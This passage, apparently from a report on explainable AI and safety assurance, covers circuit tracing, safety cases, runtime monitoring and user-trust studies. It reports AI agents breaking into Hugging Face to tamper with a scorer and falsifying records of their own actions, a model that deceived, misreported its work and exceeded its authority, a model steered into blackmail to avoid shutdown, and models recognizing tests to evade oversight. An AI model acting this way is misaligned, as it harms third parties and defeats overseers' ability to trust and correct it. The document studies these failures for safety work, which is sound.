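Removing a task's own circuit did little more damage to that task than removing another task's circuit. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one way of scoring the parts and 5.4 with another. Most of the circuits shared the same MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the parts found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

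Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but typically only about 4% of the neurons selected for a prompt belonged to the task's circuit. Features from a sparse autoencoder did little better in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

Tracing one bad answer may not be enough to repair a fault. If the trace leads to whole MLP blocks, removing them is likely to damage unrelated abilities. If it leads to neurons, most of them may matter only for that prompt, so the fault could return when someone rewords the prompt. Finding the few neurons that recur requires tracing many prompts.

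### Cases where tracing guided a change

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that sometimes gives harmful medical advice in response to a particular prompt. They traced its neurons on more than 150 variants of the prompt, which produced harmful advice between 0% and 88.5% of the time. A program sorted the neurons into 20 groups by which parts of the prompts they responded to and how they affected the output. Language models then described each group.

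The researchers tested the groups by switching them off or doubling their activations while the model answered the original prompt. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off one group of 23 neurons lowered this to 12%, and doubling its activations raised it to 90%. Switching the group off left the answers about as coherent as before. These results are good evidence that the group contributes to the fault.

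Other results show why the descriptions need testing. According to its description, one group deflected toward medication safety, and it was more influential on prompts that produced less harmful advice. This suggests that switching the group off would make the model more harmful, but doing so eliminated the harmful answers. Switching off another group did the same, although Arora and colleagues think this group handles instructions in general. They tested these changes on only one prompt, so the effect on ordinary medical questions is unclear.

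Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes another way to choose what to change, which is to look at how features connect to later features. When a model answers that grass is green, several features related to green are active. Two of them looked almost the same, judging by the text that activates them and the words they promote, but only one changed the answer when suppressed, because it fed features for naming colours. The other mainly fed features for writing colours as numerical codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked for the numerical code for green.

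The researchers ranked these connections by virtual weights, corrected for how often features are active together. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. They scored its rankings by

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

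A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it was given only the text that activates each feature, and 0.381 when it was also given the connections. Adding the words that each feature promotes lowered the score to 0.355.

This is a modest improvement on ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Another example is closer to real debugging. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. In a test where the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect.

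Both of these cases used more than a single trace. ADAG compared many prompts, and Anthropic's connections summarize how features behave across a large body of text. OpenAI's researchers also went beyond a single trace, finding the "toxic persona" feature by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

### Checking the repair

People can often change a network without knowing the internal cause of a fault. Goodfire's researchers edited a model by hand to change its emoticons, but ordinary fine-tuning worked better. Delzer and Bender compared several ways of removing shortcuts from image classifiers and found that methods using explanations generally did best. The most consistent method generates many counterfactual images, which are local explanations, and adds them to the training data rather than giving them to a person to interpret.

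Most of the other methods in the comparison require knowing which images contain the shortcut. Labelling these images by hand is often impractical, and clustering heatmaps to find them worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or exceptions to it were rare.

Rare exceptions also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose only 5 of the engineer's 1,000 test images break the link between the tag and arthritis. If a repair means the network gets four of those five right instead of one, overall accuracy improves by just 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made choosing between repaired networks unreliable.

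Hase's group tested whether an edit to a fact worked on the original prompt, then made two further checks. The new answer should also appear when someone rewords the prompt, and answers about similar subjects should stay the same. For example, if someone edits where Paris is, the model should still place Marseille in France. A local explanation of the corrected answer cannot replace either check, because both test the model on other inputs.

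### Which faults a local explanation can repair

A local explanation is sometimes enough when the fault lies in one input. If a clerk typed an applicant's income as £4,500 instead of £45,000, an attribution that singled out income could lead the bank to the mistake. The bank could then correct the entry and rerun the same network.

One heatmap can raise the suspicion that a network relies on a visible shortcut such as the hospital tag, and removing the tag from the image can show whether it affects the output. But a repair has to work on images the engineer hasn't examined. She therefore needs varied images with and without the tag to retrain and test the network, though she doesn't need a description of the network's mechanism.

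A failure on one kind of prompt is similar, except that the prompts can vary in more ways than anyone can list. Tracing many versions of the prompt can identify something in the model to suppress, but it gives less assurance that the model has no other route to the same bad answer, especially since networks often contain redundant routes.

Local explanations help least with a fault that doesn't show in any input people have examined, or with a tendency that appears only some of the time. Someone has to find the fault by other means, such as comparing models or searching the training data. If they can then produce the conditions that trigger it, broad testing may be enough to check a repair. Otherwise, they would need to understand the mechanism well enough to explain why the fault won't return.

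## What safety assurance requires

The engineer with the X-ray network knows which fault she has to remove. Before a hospital uses the network, someone has to make a harder claim, which is that no other fault is serious enough to harm patients. An assurance of this kind says what a system will not do anywhere in its stated use, including on inputs nobody has seen yet. Its general form is

P[ the system causes harm H during use U ] ≤ ε

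where U says who will use the system, for what and under which conditions, and ε is the risk that people will accept. A local explanation concerns a single input in U.

People in safety-critical industries use a *safety case* to defend claims that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why they think a system is safe enough. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It asks for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and expects a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages.

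### A simple safety case

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that maintains its customers' software, and expects the agent to carry out a million tasks in the first year. The company needs to rule out the agent doing harmful things that a customer hasn't authorized, such as breaking into another company's computers.

The easiest argument would be that the agent isn't capable of this. Developers can rely on such arguments less and less. In 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the model had become more capable in areas related to weapons, and OpenAI introduced monitors that screen GPT-5's answers for harmful biological and chemical information. Once an agent is capable of the harm, the argument has to cover what the agent tends to do and what would stop it:

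| Step in the argument | Local explanations | Known dispositions | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble the stated use | Can reveal that the agent took a task for a test | Little help | Would show which differences matter |
| In tests, the agent exceeds its authority on at most a share p of tasks | Can show why it failed a particular test | Main evidence | Not needed |
| It would do no worse in conditions nobody has tested | Can suggest conditions to try | Help only if the new conditions are similar | Main evidence, if anyone had it |
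| Safeguards miss at most a share m of its attempts | Can reveal an attempt in progress | Main evidence, for the kinds of attempt tested | Would show whether the agent could evade them |

If the steps hold, the expected number of incidents in N tasks is at most N × p × m, where p is the upper bound on the probability of an attempt per task and m is the upper bound on the fraction of attempts that safeguards miss. By the rule of three, 10,000 independent tests without a failure are still consistent with as many as 300 attempts in a million tasks. Safeguards that miss one attempt in 100 would let through three of those 300.

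The result of the multiplication is only as reliable as the third step. If the agent behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching, p is higher in use than in the tests, and m probably is too. Running many agents at once creates another problem because one agent's success can change what the others do, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Explaining one incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software when about 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning,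 and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. These agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Within hours they had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how this scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have submitted their answers and received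 full marks.

This is a good explanation of why the attack happened. It covers the agents' situation, their goal and the false belief that led from one to the other, and their messages support it. However, the investigators reached it by reading records, without experimenting on the model responsible. About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal model that OpenAI had since locked away, so the investigators could not run it again. They could not check, for example, whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that no scorer would read their transcripts.

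Many of the transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, do much of the reading. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

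METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, about the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration, their attempts at concealment and the role of the test itself. They left out three others:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it

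A safety case for the same models would need answers to all three. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one commenter objected to these omissions and to the investigators' lack of access to the main model. Greenblatt's group had stated the limits openly, and the agreed questions were reasonable for a six-day inquiry into what had happened. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions both the chain of events behind an incident and an analysis of its root causes. METR supplied much of the chain of events but, because of the agreed scope, only part of the root-cause analysis.

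An explained incident can still refute a safety case, because one counterexample disproves a claim about what a system will not do. OpenAI draws the lesson in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

METR's findings are also evidence against testing agents one at a time. After one of the agents using the shared message board reported a breakthrough, the proportion of those agents taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. A tendency could therefore be far weaker in agents tested alone than in a group.

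### Deciding from general behaviour

In September 2026, a pattern in tests led OpenAI to drop its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

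OpenAI reportedly cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release before it knew what caused the model's deceptive behavior. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes the search for a root cause and further training on the same base model as still to come. The cause may be hard to remove. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

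Knowing the model's disposition was enough to justify holding it back, because a developer has a reason not to release a model that oversteps its authority more often than the one it would replace, whatever the mechanism. Good test results alone would not have justified releasing it, because OpenAI would still have had to argue that the tests covered the conditions that matter.

Such results depend closely on test conditions, as in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tests of several OpenAI models. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, carried out an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even though the instructions explicitly excluded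 unlisted targets. These figures are good evidence that the models differ, but they don't give the rate of attacks in ordinary use, because OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and the models may have recognized the simulation.

Recognizing a test can change the result a great deal. Suppose that a model oversteps its authority in a share r of tests, recognizes a share q of them as tests, and behaves perfectly in all of those. Its rate in the remaining tests is then

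r / (1 − q)

If r is 1% and the model recognizes half of the tests, the rate in the rest is 2%. If it recognizes 95% of them, the rate in the rest is 20%. The rate in tests can also be higher than in real use. Astra sometimes went ahead with an action because it believed the action was harmless, and it might be more careful if it thought real people would suffer.

Internal evidence can help a developer choose the more convincing of two versions of a test. The developer could compare how often Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of activations mention a test under each version, but this rate can't serve as a value for q.

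Developers also have to think of the right tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

Explaining a single failure can help identify what to test. METR's account suggests three conditions to vary: whether the task is possible, whether the agent expects someone to read its transcript, and whether it can communicate with others. Combining them gives eight versions of a test, and comparing the rates of cheating would show which conditions matter and whether they matter only in combination. The explanation of one incident would then have helped researchers learn when the agent tends to cheat,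 though only for the conditions they thought to vary.

### What finding a planted flaw proves

A developer could ask auditors to search a model for hidden flaws before release. If they find none, the value of that result depends on how often their search would detect a flaw that exists. Researchers can measure this by deliberately training flaws into models and checking how often auditors find them.

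Fraser-Taliente's group ran a trial of this kind with automated investigators. Those with a natural language autoencoder traced a model's odd habits back to the flawed reward model behind them. This is evidence that the tool can uncover a hidden cause, but a single success says little about how reliably it does so. If auditors find a certain type of flaw with probability d, they will find n out of n planted flaws with probability dⁿ. Using the usual 95% confidence level, the results therefore support these lower limits:

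| Planted flaws found | Lower limit on d |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw, and auditors raise no false alarms. If they find half of such flaws, a clean audit lowers the chance to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. If they find 95%, a clean audit lowers it to about 0.6%.

Even 59 successes would be evidence only of how well auditors find flaws like the planted ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they can think of and train into a model, and a tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave different traces. Finding the planted flaw also doesn't show that the model has no others. Passing the test makes the auditors' next clean result more informative, but it doesn't make the audited model safer.

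### Watching outputs as the model produces them

A developer who cannot rule out a bad tendency in advance can try to detect it when the model acts on it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded a system that reads a model's activations at every token it produces. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For likely violations of critical security limits, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

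An activation classifier flags an output without explaining it, relying on the tendency of certain activation patterns to accompany certain kinds of misconduct. This makes it useful for the last step of the safety case, which is to estimate how many attempts at misconduct the safeguards miss. It is much weaker evidence that the model has no tendency to make such attempts, especially if they look unlike anything the classifier has learned to detect.

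False alarms limit how sensitive a misconduct classifier can be. If 100 of a million runs involve misconduct, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 will produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A person or another model then needs a local explanation of each flagged run to work out what happened.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has proposed using local explanations to detect possible bad behaviour. People would explain why a network behaves as it usually does on trusted inputs, then flag any later output that this explanation doesn't account for. They would not have to discover the bad behaviour beforehand or know what form it might take.

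For example, when the classifier with a hidden trigger of 40 variables outputs 1 on an ordinary input, the explanation is practically always that x1 and x2 are both 1. If someone uses the trigger while x1 is 0, the classifier outputs 1 but this explanation fails, so the alarm can go off the first time this happens.

Deciding what counts as a different explanation is much harder when the network is a language model. The circuits found for similar prompts can differ even when the mechanism seems to be the same, so a system that compared lists of edges would raise false alarms over harmless changes of wording. Comparing explanations therefore requires a general account of which differences matter, and nobody has one for a large model.

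The usual reason for an output can also be a bad one. If the arthritis network relies on a hospital's tag in the trusted images, that reliance would count as normal and wouldn't be flagged. The level of detail in an explanation matters too. Described broadly, the Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score, as an agent does on any test. A more detailed description would separate cheating from honest work, but it would also separate a new, legitimate solution from the familiar ones. People would have to choose a level of detail at which dangerous reasons look unusual and harmless ones don't.

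The proposal still seems promising because it needs a less complete general account than a full safety case does. The account has to cover what normally produces the output, not everything else the network might do. But someone also has to act on the alarm in time, which is easier when the output is a diagnosis awaiting a doctor's review than when an agent has already sent a command.

### What OpenAI asks of a safety case

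On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for how well it does on tasks, and don't cover the use of the finished model.

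The measures fall under three headings. For alignment, developers should clean up the training tasks, avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in them, and stop training if the model recognizes tests more often than a set limit. For containment, they should have strong models attack the systems that confine them, then fix the weaknesses this reveals. For monitoring, they should keep tamper-proof transcripts, detect misconduct as it happens, and pause the affected run automatically. OpenAI also wants to hide a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

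Most of this concerns dispositions and safeguards, and none of the measures in the newspaper's account requires an explanation of the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. The approach makes sense if no such explanation is available, and OpenAI has accepted delays to follow it. In August it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it restricts what models can access there.

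The November statement emphasises *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set limit on capabilities. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor.

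A safety case built on monitoring depends on a very large number of local explanations, one for every run that raises an alarm. Trusting them requires general knowledge of the model, because its written reasoning may match what it does in tests but stop matching under pressure or after further training. If that happens, the monitor may miss problems, and the runs it misses will look like runs without any. Monitorability is therefore also a disposition of the model, and a developer has to show that it holds in the conditions where the monitor matters most.

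The December proposal also raises a verification problem. OpenAI favours measuring capabilities partly by how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and has published its own results. InfoCom notes that these results come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Feakins and colleagues' definition requires a defensible argument, which is difficult for outsiders to test if they cannot reproduce the evidence.

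### How deep the understanding has to go

Researchers disagree most about the third step of the safety case, which concerns conditions nobody has tested. Kästner and Crook think this step requires knowing a network's functional organization. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in an April 2025 essay that called for more focus on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network do. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

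The case for having a tool to inspect a model's internals before systems become very powerful starts with the limits of testing. A system that can recognize a test can behave well during it and differently elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind won't expose the difference. Reading its written reasoning won't either, if it has learned to leave things out, but an independent view of its internals might. That view would be most valuable before the first serious failure, because a powerful enough system could do irreversible damage before anyone had an incident to investigate. The weakness of this argument is that its timetable, five to ten years from 2025, is long at the present pace of development. The argument therefore supports slowing down at least as much as it supports interpretability research.

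Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the tool will ever exist. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare a large model to the weather or the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of tracing every molecule or neuron. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, a much simpler program ought to do the same job.

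A short account of a model keeps the main patterns and drops the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Interpretability research has also had disappointing results. In one project, researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled a single task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they failed to beat a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

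Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then measuring or changing those patterns directly. This has worked fairly well for altering tendencies, and OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature and Anthropic's persona vectors are somewhat similar. But a vector averaged over examples also loses the exceptions, so the argument about rare cases counts against their approach too. They may be right that top-down methods are the better investment, but they have not shown how those methods would support the third step.

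Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception but is still worth having as another layer of defence. An extra layer helps if it fails for different reasons from the others. Suppose tests miss 10% of dangerous models and monitoring misses 10% of those that remain, so 1% get past both. An internal check that misses half of these would be a poor method on its own, but it would cut the figure to 0.5%. If it misses every model that the other two miss, it adds nothing. An internal check is therefore most useful against a model that recognizes tests and leaves things out of its written reasoning, since this would defeat both tests and monitoring for much the same reason.

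Defenders of full understanding think this gives up too early. They compare current methods to fixing software by printing out a few values at a time, which yields scattered clues and can mislead the programmer. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can expose several false assumptions at once. They also argue that a developer who knows why a safety technique works has some chance of predicting when it will stop working, while one who knows only that it passed the tests may find out from an accident. They would judge the search for full understanding by what ten years of work might produce, and they consider research on very small or specially trained networks a sensible place to start. Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits are the kind of progress they have in mind.

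The difficulty is ruling out effects from the rest of the network, which Gross and colleagues found hard even with a single layer. Being certain that a model will never break into other computers would require showing that no part of it, however obscure, could lead it to do so. Models can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what any one part does. If a strong argument is enough in place of proof, the gap between full understanding and Nanda's extra layer of safety becomes much smaller.

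The defenders are right that tests alone cannot settle the third step, but as their critics point out, nobody can yet settle it from the mechanism of a large model either. A developer who has to decide now can make that step smaller by restricting the system. The company with the software agent could limit the agent to a few well-tested tools, keep it from communicating with other agents, and require a person's approval for anything that would be hard to undo. These limits make the agent less useful, but they leave fewer untested conditions for the safety case to cover.

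## What user trust requires

A loan officer who uses the bank's network every day is unlikely to read a safety case that runs to hundreds of pages. She sees one application at a time, with the network's recommendation and perhaps an explanation, and has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. She mainly needs to know when the network is likely to be wrong. The applicant did not choose the network and may encounter it only once, when the bank refuses his loan. He needs to know why, so that he can correct a mistake, challenge the decision or improve his chances next time.

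### Trust and warranted reliance

Trust can be a feeling of confidence, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. *Warranted reliance* is the behavior of accepting a network's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong.

Suppose a network makes 50 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 42 are right. An officer who accepts them all is right 84% of the time. If she instead accepts 40 of the right ones and rejects 4 of the 8 wrong ones, she makes 44 correct decisions, or 88%, because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one. If explanations then lead her to accept one more right recommendation and one more wrong one, she trusts the network more, but she is still right 88% of the time.

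Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. At that level, differences in explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Even a much stronger correlation would not show that the trust was warranted.

More trust can also make reliance worse. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains a model's decisions in conversation. People's greater trust and stronger sense of understanding partly explained why they relied on the AI too much. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, with or without local explanations. The explanations directly reduced the cases in which consulting the AI made a decision worse, but they also raised trust in its competence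 and made people feel that the AI was more responsible for the outcome. This encouraged overreliance, which led to more bad decisions.

### Predicting what a network will do

An officer who understood the network could predict its outputs on new applications. *Simulatability* is how well a person can do this after seeing explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured simulatability with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

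In the *forward* test, the students:

1. studied 16 examples with the network's outputs but no explanations
2. predicted its outputs for new inputs
3. studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations
4. predicted its outputs for the same new inputs again

In the *counterfactual* test, students saw an input and the network's output, then predicted what the network would output for an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

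The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations. It groups the same 2,166 responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
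| A similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that would change the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records, and similar examples in the counterfactual test. One such result would be expected by chance. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 12 points, so the study could have missed smaller benefits. But in the forward test, the students also saw the examples a second time, which may have helped them regardless of the explanations.

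A correct explanation of one output may not help users predict another. In one failure, the network classified a review as positive, and an anchor attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict how the network would classify a version with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The anchor applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave them no guidance.

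The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, so asking people whether an explanation is good may be a poor test of whether it helps them.

### Overrating one's understanding

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people overestimate what they learn about a whole model from local explanations. Participants, 40 supervised by a moderator and 107 online, played private lenders. The model, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default. Participants could study 16 loan requests at a time, with each fact shaded by its SHAP value, and enter invented borrowers to see the model's predictions.

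They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Stage | Moderated study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, participants answered 2.85 of the eight test questions correctly in the moderated study and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had right after exploring the explanations.

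Their ratings fell only after they saw their test results. They could not tell how badly they were doing while taking the test, and an officer who never checks her expectations against the network's outputs might not notice her mistakes either. The study shows that people felt they understood more than they did. It doesn't show that SHAP values made them worse at predicting the model, because nobody took the test after seeing only predictions.

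A global explanation may not solve this problem. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) compared local and global explanations of models that predict heart disease. The models were small decision trees, so the explanations could state their actual rules. A local explanation gave the one rule that applied to the patient, while a global explanation listed every rule for high risk and pointed out the patient's. The researchers analysed answers from 49 participants, who each saw both kinds of explanation, with simpler and more complex trees, and then marked which patient details mattered to the model.

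| | Local, simple | Local, complex | Global, simple | Global, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of details marked wrongly | 7% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| Felt able to predict for another patient (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Most participants preferred the global explanations, although they made more mistakes with them. The comparison of mistakes is somewhat unfair, because the right answer for a local explanation included only the details in one rule, while for a global explanation it included every detail in the tree. As the second row shows, participants felt about as able to predict the model's output for another patient after seeing one rule as after seeing all the rules for high risk, even though another patient might fall under a different rule. Sivaprasad and colleagues did not test whether participants could make these predictions.

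Other experiments suggest that people learn most when they can connect the two kinds of explanation. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), participants working with images were 69% accurate without explanations, 65% with global ones, and 82% with both global and local ones. *Incremental XAI* (2024) found that local explanations helped people predict a system's outputs on cases that came with an explanation, but not on later cases that didn't. People did better on those later cases if they had learned explanations that each covered a group of cases, or a general rule with adjustments for special cases. A single simple rule for all cases was quick to use but less helpful, because it was less faithful to the system.

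### Making better decisions

Someone who can't predict what a network will do might still benefit from its explanations, for example if an implausible one alerted her to a mistake. Many early experiments seemed to confirm that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with help, while the AI scored 87% alone. Any explanation that persuaded people to accept more of the AI's answers would have raised their scores.

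Gagan Bansal's group therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right. They earned a bonus for high scores, but those classifying reviews could not get it by accepting every AI suggestion.

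On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on beer reviews and exam questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explaining wrong answers made people 5% more accurate, perhaps because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot.

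The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They had to suspect a mistake and solve the problem themselves to find the right answer.

Two other experiments had similar results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an AI's predictions improved people's decisions, but adding explanations had no significant effect. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) asked 1,200 people to identify species in pictures. They were more accurate with an AI's help, but explanations added no significant benefit, and the participants were not significantly better at the task afterward.

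One reason may be that many explanations give people little information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, estimating how much useful information the explanations added to what people already used. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive text, but none added much useful information when the task was to classify the sentiment of text. Someone who can read a beer review probably gains little from having the word "delicious" highlighted.

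Explanations can also affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025) found that local explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do. So even an officer who thinks hard about each explanation may be misled.

### Where the recent reviews disagree

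*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received predictions alone by only 0.09. With a difference of 0.09, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of those who saw only predictions.

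Even this small benefit is doubtful. The estimated benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example, so switching from one of these types to another is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

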